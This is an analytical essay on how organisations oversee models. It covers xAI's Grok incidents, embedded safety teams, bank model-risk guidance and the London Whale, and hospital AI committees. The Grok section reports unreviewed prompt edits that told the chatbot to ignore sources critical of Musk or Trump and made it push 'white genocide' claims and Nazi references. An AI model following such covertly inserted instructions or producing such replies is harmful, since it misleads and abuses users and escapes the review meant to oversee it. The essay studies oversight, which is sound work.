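In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's publicly visible system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his view that "the system is working as it should". But by his own account, nobody else at xAI had reviewed the change before users found it.

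The second change went live at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning in May. Grok began telling people who had asked about baseball or video games about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk often makes himself. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got such an answer after sending it a photograph from a dog show. Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", Newsday (2025) reported. This time the company did have a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The process seems to have relied on employees choosing to follow it.

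xAI promised to make it a lock, so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the public to inspect. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company was setting up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

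The third failure came less than two months later, when Grok posted the replies with Nazi references. The change to the code around the model had restored old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Reviewers who had to check every edit to the prompt could easily have missed this, because the old lines returned through a software update. Reviews have to cover everything the model receives, including retrieved documents like the marketing department's page about the sixty-day guarantee.

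According to xAI's account in Engadget, the update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and stayed up for 16 hours, until around 3 p.m. the next day. Staff saw bad replies that morning and began investigating at once, so at least three hours passed before they switched Grok's replies off. The engineers investigated carefully, running experiments that included removing parts of the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. They could have switched the replies off first and investigated afterwards, since they already knew the replies were unacceptable.

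They needed experiments to find the line, though, so there is a limit to what a reviewer can catch by reading. xAI also blamed an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which sounds harmless but can produce hateful replies to hateful posts. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Somebody has to test a new instruction on realistic posts, including nasty ones, before it goes live.

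Willison checked xAI's published prompt history for the line about political correctness and found it missing. xAI was updating the history by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. This would also help inside a company, because colleagues in other departments could see each change without relying on the product team to mention it.

All three explanations come from xAI, and outsiders have had little means of checking them. It is clearer that the company kept safety close to development. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left in February 2026, led both research and safety, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, has sued xAI. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to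 his supervisors that the company was not putting safety first in developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety issues to its leaders. This is one side's account, but if it is true, Kim's complaints went to the people with the most reason to dislike them, and he lost his job just before he could raise the issues with more senior people.

### When the company reorganizes

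Social media companies have more experience with this than AI laboratories do. Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on election interference and political misinformation. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company broke up the team and spread its staff among other groups. Facebook said it had moved the work into a larger central team so that methods developed for elections could also be used against other problems, such as health misinformation. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked internal documents, believed the company had decided that the danger ended with the vote. She said that after the breakup she no longer trusted Facebook to spend what safety required.

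Both accounts can be true. Spreading specialists across teams can improve many products at once, but it also leaves nobody specifically responsible for elections. The timing looked terrible when a crowd attacked the US Capitol five weeks after the break-up, although nobody can know what an intact team would have noticed or been allowed to do.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk reviews for new features and updates, according to internal documents that reporters obtained in May 2025. Human reviewers had previously done most of this work. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues.

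That division of labor could be sensible, because human reviewers who must approve every minor change, such as a new button color, have less time for anything else. But whether it works depends heavily on who decides that a feature is low-risk. If that decision is based on the questionnaire, the product team controls what the reviewer sees, and even an honest team can leave out a risk it hasn't thought of. Regular human checks on a random sample of the "low-risk" decisions would show how often this happens.

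### What people in the job report

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with "ethics owners", people whose job is to raise such problems from inside Silicon Valley technology companies. It describes three beliefs that shaped their work: that talented engineers are the best judges of the ethics of what they build, that ethical problems have technical solutions, and that a company can do only as much good as the market will pay for. An ethics owner who accepts these beliefs can get things done, but mainly things the company was already inclined to do. This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, except that here the overseer arrives with different views and has to adopt the company's language to be heard.

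In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers who tried to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for their concerns in companies organized around launches. The concerns were hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets. Frequent reorganizations disrupted the relationships and knowledge the work relied on. As a result, people who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalized backgrounds.

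The study came out two years before the GPT-4o update, but its second finding describes the testers' position fairly well, since they had an impression to set against the other side's A/B test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this.

Interviews are limited evidence. People whose advice a company ignored will remember the times they were right, and a product manager might describe the same meetings differently. These studies also don't compare embedded staff with staff in separate units, who may face similar trouble with launches and reorganizations. They show how an embedded overseer can lose an argument, but not how often this happens or whether it would happen less under another arrangement.

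### The five tests applied to an embedded team

An embedded team does much better on one of the five tests than on the others.

| Test | Usual answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | The head of the product or research group | Facebook dispersed its Civic Integrity staff |
| Who funds it? | The budget that also pays for launches | The retailer's web team pays for the analyst's time |
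| What can it see? | Nearly everything | OpenAI staff traced the goblins to one reward signal |
| What can it stop? | Its own recent changes, but seldom a launch | OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in days, after launching it despite testers' doubts |
| Whom can it tell? | Its own managers | Kim says that he complained to his supervisors |

The team's good view of the model is worth keeping, and a company can fix some of the weak answers without reorganizing. The simplest fix is to let anyone on the team undo a change or switch off a feature at once, without permission, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Launching a change, or switching a feature back on after a fault, should need the agreement of someone outside the product line. Under this rule, OpenAI could have made its Sunday-night edit just as quickly, but someone other than the people who wanted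 the launch would have had to weigh the testers' doubts the week before.

A hospital needs a safe substitute ready before it switches off a warning system that nurses rely on. Outside approval also slows down harmless changes, and a reviewer with too many to read will start approving them unread. A company could reserve the full procedure for changes that affect many people or a lot of money, provided that someone outside the team checks how the team decides which changes qualify.

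At the retailer, the rule would let the analyst send refund questions to human staff the day she finds the 9 percent error rate, and the sales director would have to persuade someone in another department to turn the automatic answers back on. The analyst might still hesitate, because the head of the web team writes her annual review.

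## How did banks separate owning a model from challenging it, and did that work?

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk called SR 11-7. It addressed the analyst's predicament for large US banks long before retailers had chatbots. A third supervisor, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

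Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The supervisors were thinking of models that produce numbers, such as a borrower's chance of default or the amount a trading desk might lose in a day. They warned that even a sound model becomes risky when a bank uses it for a purpose its builders didn't plan for, as happened with the retailer's warranty disputes.

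### The roles under SR 11-7

The supervisors split the work into ownership, controls and compliance. A business unit that uses a model takes on its risk, so the model owner normally works there. The owner must make sure the model has been validated, report changes promptly and give the validators the information they need. At the retailer, the owner would have been the sales director, who would have found it harder to treat wrong refunds as the web team's problem.

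Risk-control staff measure the risk, set limits on it and manage independent validation. They should have "the authority to restrict the use of models", which is the stop authority that the analyst lacked. They can let a model run before validation is finished, but only temporarily and under conditions such as a deadline. Compliance means making sure that owners and control staff follow the bank's policy. Internal audit judges whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board. Auditors who did some of the validation must not take part in that judgment.

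The supervisors wanted effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they work somewhat independently of its developers and when the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. Competence includes knowing the line of business as well as the mathematics. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the backing of senior managers, and a bank can demonstrate it by showing models it changed because of a validator's findings.

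The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that validators should generally have no stake in the result. Separate reporting lines could help, they said, but independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Developers and users could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically and ran further checks.

### One credit model, from launch to audit

A hypothetical bank makes $2 billion of car loans a year. Its developers build a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and the head of car lending becomes the model owner. The validators report to the chief risk officer. Before launch, they read the documentation, check the calculations and test the model on loans the developers had set aside. Nearly all the data come from loans of five years or less, but the lending division is about to start offering seven-year loans. Because the bank has no results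 for seven-year loans yet, the validators approve the model on the condition that the division not use it for seven-year loans above $30,000 until it has a year of results. The head of car lending appeals to the chief risk officer, who upholds the restriction.

After launch, the bank checks that the data feeds still work and compares the model's estimates with those of a credit bureau. It also compares predicted defaults with actual ones (back-testing) and counts how often loan officers override the model. A high override rate usually means the model needs work. At this bank, officers overturn 6 percent of the model's rejections and almost none of its approvals, probably because of their bonuses as well as the model's faults.

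The lending staff also suggest improvements, and the supervisors expected these suggestions to cause trouble. Suppose the model sorts applicants into ten groups that each receive $200 million of loans. It overestimates the default rate by one percentage point in five groups and underestimates it by one point in the other five, so the errors cancel out. Lending managers soon complain, correctly, that the bank is turning away good customers in the first five groups, and the developers fix those estimates. Nobody complains about the other five, where the bank is lending too freely. The model is now more accurate in half the groups and no worse in the rest, but it understates the year's total defaults by $10 million.

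In SR 11-7, the supervisors called users' challenges "asymmetric" because users are less likely to question an output that helps them. They added that users focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay, and may conclude that a model carries little risk because its results look good for the bank. They still valued users' knowledge, but told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

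Banks also had to review each model at least once a year. At the car-loan bank, the first review shows that 3.4 percent of borrowers with seven-year loans have defaulted, while the model predicted 2.5 percent. The developers adjust the model, and the validators compare the old and new versions against actual results before the bank switches. Internal audit then checks the validators' records and the $30,000 restriction, and finds 140 loans above the limit. The validators were right to set the limit a year earlier, but nobody told the team that maintains the application software, so the lending division has been ignoring it by accident ever since.

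### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had most of these roles in place in January 2012, nine months after the supervisors issued SR 11-7. Its Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion in excess deposits. The office's London traders held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts, in amounts large enough to disturb world credit markets. These "London Whale" trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the decisions from nearly 90,000 documents, recorded calls and interviews, and quotes the bank's task force at length.

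JPMorgan limited its trading risk partly through value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day in ordinary markets. Losses should exceed the bank's VaR figure on about five days in a hundred. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. On January 16, 2012, the office's trades pushed VaR over both limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days.

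The office could have sold some of its positions, but it was already working on changing the models that measured its risk. In December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Of that, $7 billion would come from changes to the models, including the VaR model.

| Job | Who did it | Position |
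|---|---|---|
| Requesting the new VaR model | Javier Martin-Artajo | Oversaw the trading |
| Building it | Patrick Hagan, who had never designed a VaR model | Worked for Martin-Artajo |
| Reviewing and approving it | The Model Review Group | The bank's risk division, outside the investment office |
| Running it every day | Patrick Hagan | Worked for Martin-Artajo |
| Watching the office's limits | The office's risk managers, including Keith Stephan | Inside the office; Stephan's name was also on the new model |
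| Raising the bank's limit | Jamie Dimon and John Hogan | Chief executive and chief risk officer |

There was a reasonable argument for replacing the old model, which may well have overstated the risk. Losses should have exceeded its figure about a dozen times a year, but Hagan told investigators that they had not done so once in the previous year. But as the supervisors had predicted, the traders noticed a model's error when it worked against them. They had much less reason to examine errors in the replacement. Hagan had written that the new method would tend to give higher figures. When it gave lower ones, he didn't know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. For January 27, the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. Nobody at the bank seems to have challenged the difference at the time.

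The calculation ran on spreadsheets, with data entered by hand, and the Model Review Group called the process "error prone". The group asked for plans to fix the problems, but nobody set dates and the office never completed the work. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months, but this time it did only limited back-testing. Martin-Artajo had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", and the bank's task force later found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result. On January 27, a member of the risk division agreed in an email that the model could go into use before the review was complete if January's tests looked all right. The bank approved the model on January 30. The task force later found a calculation error that had probably halved the measured volatility.

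The limit should have changed with the model. If the new VaR was half the old one, the office needed a limit of about $48 million to allow the same amount of risk. Someone recommended $70 million, which was still generous, but the bank left the limit at $95 million. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained to investigators that "everything can't happen at once". The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March, and under the new model the office never broke its limit again. A company that changes how it scores a chatbot's answers can make the same mistake by keeping the old pass mark.

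The bank had another warning besides VaR. Its central modeling team ran a measure that estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a very bad year. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion by February 22, though technical trouble left the team without results for five weeks in between. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers "look like garbage". The head of the central team replied that the model hadn't changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. Martin-Artajo disputed both the positions and the method. The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure describes an extreme case and doesn't forecast the year's result. But the portfolio's risk had plainly gone up, and the central team had found the reason early enough that the bank could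 have prevented the largest trades of late March.

### Why the review failed

SR 11-7 already covered most of what went wrong. Supervisors had warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to model risk and had asked banks to test old and new versions of a model against actual outcomes. Banks were not supposed to use a model with significant deficiencies until they had fixed them, except under very tight constraints.

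The review group would have done fairly well on the five tests. It worked for the risk division, so the traders did not appoint its staff and presumably did not fund it. It could see enough to find real faults, could withhold approval, and could take its concerns to the chief risk officer. In the supervisors' terms, it had reasonable incentives and enough competence, but it either lacked influence or didn't use it. The chief risk officer had just approved a higher limit on the understanding that a new model was coming, and reviewers who refused would have put the bank back in breach. An OCC official told the Senate investigators that the reviewers should have held firm at exactly this point, and that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk.

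The risk managers inside the investment office were in a weaker position. The bank's task force reported that some of them did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices. Irvin Goldman had become the office's chief risk officer that same January. When the breach occurred, he told Hogan that the "most important" remedy was the new model, and ranked selling or offsetting positions below it.

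Senior attention did not help much either. The email about the temporary limit predicted a 44 percent fall in the office's VaR, and Dimon replied "I approve". He later told investigators that such decisions normally took "seconds" because they relied on the risk team's recommendation. The OCC also had copies of the bank's emails about the new model but asked no questions until after the losses.

None of this proves that separating owners from challengers is useless. The guidance was new, and JPMorgan had only partly separated the two roles, since the man who built the model also ran it and worked for the trading side. Successful reviews also go unnoticed, because they prevent the losses that would prompt an investigation. If the Model Review Group had rejected the model in January, the Senate would have had nothing to investigate, and reviewers at many other banks may have rejected models.

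The bank's own remedies focused on strengthening the position of those who oversee risk. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a review committee of the board recommended that the directors' risk committee agree to any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and have a say in the officer's pay. It also wanted regular reports to directors on model approvals and broken limits, and more risk expertise in internal audit. The board cut Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. These changes make it safer to report bad news and riskier to ignore it, but they don't make a reviewer ask why a risk figure has halved. To address that, the Senate subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. This would add scrutiny to the changes that users are least likely to question.

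### What larger samples of banks show

A single disaster can't show whether independent oversight usually helps. Economists have studied banks in larger numbers, though often on neighboring questions.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than seventy large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected factors such as the chief risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

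This supports the idea that rank and pay give a risk officer influence. It's weaker evidence that the influence made banks safer, because cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured risk management as a whole, without recording who validated the models, so a bank with a poor validation team could still score well.

Two other studies look at the models' figures. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) followed 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012 and counted the days on which a bank's trading losses exceeded its own VaR. The banks reported VaR at the 99 percent level, so losses that large should have occurred about once in a hundred trading days, or less than once a quarter. They occurred more often in the quarter after a bank's equity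 capital fell. A bank short of capital has a motive to report low risk, because lower reported risk reduces the capital the rules require it to hold.

Turbulent markets could also explain the pattern, since they both reduce capital and cause losses that honestly built models didn't predict. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the fact that the capital rules raise the penalty for underestimating risk in steps. The benefit of underreporting therefore jumps at certain points, and the banks' behavior changed around those points as expected if they were responding to that incentive.

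Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks that shared the same large corporate loans. Each bank uses its own model to estimate the borrower's chance of default, but the estimates should be close because the borrower is the same. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than the others, by up to about one percentage point across a portfolio. Their estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that their models had lost information and were not simply more optimistic.

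These two studies find that models err in the direction that benefits their users, which shows that someone needs to challenge the models. Neither study compares banks with strong and weak validation teams, so they don't show that such challenges succeed. If anything, the findings are a little discouraging, because US capital rules already required independent validation, or independent review of the validation, for trading models. Either the validators missed the bias or they couldn't get anyone to correct it.

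### SR 26-2 against SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's text is much shorter and differs mostly in what it leaves out.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Rests on incentives, competence and influence | Rests on expertise, independence and standing |
| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result; actions and outcomes decide | Enough independence "to maintain objectivity"; rigor matters rather than organizational structure |
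| Model owner | Answers for a model's use and performance | No such role, though banks benefit from "well-defined accountability" |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | Limits on use are an option, but no one in particular has the power to impose them |
| Criticism from users | Useful, but weak and asymmetric | Useful, with no warning about bias |
| Use before validation | Possible where, for example, data are lacking, with other controls in place | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
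| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Internal audit | Judges the whole framework and reports to the board | Similar role, in banks where audit takes part |
| Main audience | Banks generally, with a $1 billion threshold in the FDIC's version | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Consequence of ignoring it | No explicit exemption from criticism | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

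The sentence about structure is less new than its wording suggests. Under the 2011 text, a bank could already argue that its validators were independent in practice, whatever their reporting lines. But SR 26-2 drops the presumption that validators would normally have no stake in whether the model passed. It mentions conflicts between developers and validators as something for banks to consider, but lets banks decide how to handle them.

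The agencies gave general reasons for the revision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, along with advances in modeling. The agencies wanted to match a bank's effort to the risk its models carry. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a small bank with a few simple models gains little from reviewing each one every year, and validators who spend time documenting harmless models have less time for dangerous ones.

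JPMorgan's experience also gives the new wording some support. The bank had a formally separate review group, but the group hurriedly approved a model that ran on spreadsheets. A supervisor who looked only at reporting lines would have been satisfied. Aghion and Tirole argue that an overseer's real authority depends on understanding the proposal, so banks that are free to put validators beside the business may also get better reviews.

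Rigor is hard to judge from outside. An examiner can find out in an afternoon who writes the validators' performance reviews, but finding out whether the validators did a good job may mean repeating much of their work. Although structure is a poor substitute for rigor, an outsider can check it before losses occur. The studies of underreported risk also give banks and supervisors more reason than they had in 2011 to worry about users who profit from a model's errors, yet SR 26-2 omits the earlier warning about them.

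Losing the explicit power to restrict a model seems worse. Effective challenge in the new text still includes enough standing "to effect any change", so a bank can give its control staff this power, and many presumably will keep their current arrangements. But when a head of lending wants to overrule a validator, the validator won't be able to cite supervisory text that grants the power. The exception for urgent business needs makes this more likely to matter. In January 2012 the investment office would have called its need urgent, since it was in breach of a limit and the new model would end the breach. SR 26-2 would still have called for attention to the model's limitations and perhaps for closer monitoring, which is roughly what the action plans promised.

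The statement about criticism probably changes daily practice more than it changes the law. Supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law, and the agencies can still act when poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC found such practices involving JPMorgan's VaR models in November 2012, six months after the bank had withdrawn the new model. A validator who wants to stop a model in January needs support before regulators make such a finding.

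### Generative AI falls between the documents

A bank's refund assistant would fall outside SR 26-2, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as starting a payment.) Banks are supposed to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such tools need. Older kinds of machine learning, including most credit models, remain covered in fairly detailed guidance. Banks therefore have much less advice on the AI they are now installing than on the technology they have used for decades.

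The agencies knew they were leaving a gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information (a public call for comments) on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers generative and agentic systems under the name "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order.

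The framework restores some of the missing questions. Examiners can look at who monitors a system, who is accountable for its use, and whether internal audit and independent challenge provide evidence that the controls work. It also ranks systems by what could happen if they fail, which is better than ranking them by how advanced they are. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that helps staff write drafts. But the framework describes what examiners may consider, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It does not instruct them to appoint an owner for a chatbot, for example.

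Commentators disagree on whether this is enough. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. Stanley (2026) accepts in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that definitive guidance may be impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee also wants the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

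The agencies have a point about timing, since detailed rules written in 2023 would have described chatbots that answered questions, and by 2026 banks were considering agents that act. But the most useful parts of SR 11-7 were naming an owner and letting someone outside the business restrict a model. These had little to do with technology and would work about as well for an agent as for a credit-scoring model.

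### Britain names a person

British supervisors have moved toward more personal responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Each of these banks must give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework. Under the UK's senior managers regime, regulators approve the people in such posts and can take action against them personally if they fail to take reasonable steps. Model owners, developers and users keep their own duties.

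SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly than either American text, because its definition includes systems with qualitative output. A system that writes answers to customers can therefore count as a model without a separate document for generative AI.

It would have helped JPMorgan in January 2012 to have a named senior manager answerable for the whole framework. Several people knew that the VaR model was changing while the limit stayed the same, and each could reasonably think that a review already under way would deal with the question. Naming one manager would at least have made clear who had to settle it. Personal liability also gives that manager a reason to support a validator who has concerns, because the manager bears part of any loss but receives none of the traders' bonuses.

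Holding a named manager responsible can also lead that manager to care mainly about having a complete file, because a validator's signature protects the manager whether or not the validator had time to check the model. There is little evidence so far on whether SS1/23 has improved British banks' models. Dimon took responsibility for JPMorgan's losses and gave up half a year's pay, but he had approved the higher limit in two words. To find out whether a named manager is doing better, a supervisor would have to ask what that person read before signing and whether they have ever refused to sign.

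## What happens when a hospital gives the job to a committee?

British supervisors want one senior manager to be accountable for a bank's models, but American hospitals have mostly given the work to committees. The members come from medicine, law, software and other fields, and often have another job. A committee like this is partly embedded, because some members use the models themselves, and partly independent, because it generally reports to the hospital's leaders rather than to the department that wants the tool.

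### Why hospitals chose committees

For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six US health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) that had recently set up AI oversight, and interviewed people at others. The committees review each AI tool and judge whether it is safe, fair, effective and lawful for that system's own patients. Members can come from clinical care, IT, law, privacy, ethics, compliance and finance, though some systems had a team of only one to three people. Many systems wanted patients to take part, but legal and practical obstacles made it hard to show outsiders the full review, so some brought in ethics specialists who knew about patients' opinions.

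A committee suits a hospital because no single person knows enough to judge a model alone. For a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hospital needs someone who understands the statistics, a doctor who knows what early sepsis looks like, a nurse who will have to answer the alarms, and probably a lawyer who knows the legal consequences if staff ignore them.

Governments also put pressure on hospitals. In September 2022, California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of the commercial decision tools they used and a contact for whoever was checking each tool for unequal effects. To answer, a hospital had to know which tools it was using. A federal rule of May 2024 required health systems to make a "reasonable effort" to find and reduce discrimination from tools that guide patient care.

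The committees differ a lot in power. In some health systems, the person whose budget pays for the tool makes the final decision and the committee only advises. In others, the committee decides, or executives do after hearing from it. Parker and colleagues also report that when a committee recommends against a tool, the decision-makers may call the tool a high priority, and the committee may then have to work with the developer or the tool's internal sponsor to reduce the risks. That is reasonable if the fault is fixable. But JPMorgan's reviewers also settled for a list of repairs, and the investment office never finished them.

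### What hospitals told the government

The best figures come from questions that the US health department pays the American Hospital Association to include in a regular survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The association invited the chief executive of every US hospital to take part, and asked for answers from whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. Of the nonfederal general hospitals, 2,253 (51 percent) responded between April and September 2024.

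Of these hospitals, 71 percent used predictive AI within their electronic records. These models classify patients or give them a risk score. The hospitals that used them reported in the survey who was accountable for evaluating them, and could choose more than one answer.

| Who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals using it |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
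| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

In all, 74 percent named more than one. After launch, 79 percent evaluated or monitored at least some of their models, and 58 percent did so for all or most. Another 18 percent did not know, which leaves about 3 percent that reported no monitoring. The hospitals had picked the people who answered "don't know" for their knowledge of hospital systems. Somebody in another department may well have been monitoring the models, but the person in charge of the software apparently hadn't heard about it.

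These figures probably make hospitals look somewhat better than they are. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location between hospitals that answered the survey and those that didn't, but they couldn't adjust for hospitals that ignored it because their oversight was poor. Most of the hospitals also belong to larger systems, so a single system's committee may be counted dozens of times. And the question covered only the evaluation of models, which is one part of owning them, so a hospital could name four accountable bodies even if none of them could switch a model off.

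The shares in the table add up to an average of about 2.8 bodies per hospital. Chang and colleagues compare this to how banks separate operations, risk control and audit. The comparison holds if the bodies do different jobs and at least one checks the others, but the survey only counted them. If three bodies each believe they share the same job, they may do it worse than a single body that knows it is responsible.

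Suppose an oversight body working carefully has a 60 percent chance of catching a fault. If a hospital has three such bodies working independently, at least one catches the fault 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each relaxes because the other two are there, and its chance of catching the fault falls to 20 percent, at least one catches it only 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). If they all read the same dashboard, the figure is lower still, because they tend to miss the same things.

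Later surveys do not yet show which kind of hospital is more common. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, went back to the 2024 answers and found that 31.5 percent of hospitals were already using generative AI, some without complete safeguards. Hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning to start within a year than to have started, so some careful hospitals seem to have been waiting. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked about AI again in its latest questionnaire, but no newer figures on accountability seem to have been published.

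### Michigan turns off its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies hospital records software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and Michigan alerted staff when the score reached 6. In spring 2020 the hospital took in many COVID-19 patients, and a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had in the data used to develop the model.

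The nurses noticed first, reporting a rise in alerts to a level that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The committee stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee chose to "decommission" the model, while other accounts describe a pause.

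Singh and others then checked the nurses' impression against the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). They counted one alert for each day a patient's score reached 6, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
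|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

By the third week, alerts had risen by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. At the old rate of alerts per patient, there would have been about 620 alerts a day, less than half the actual number.

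The total number of alerts barely changed at first, because hospitals were canceling routine surgery while the remaining patients set off more alerts. Anyone tracking only the total would have seen nothing odd until the second week after the first case, a week after the share of patients with an alert began to climb. If Michigan's alerts followed the average, its response was fast for a committee, coming within about two weeks of the total starting to rise.

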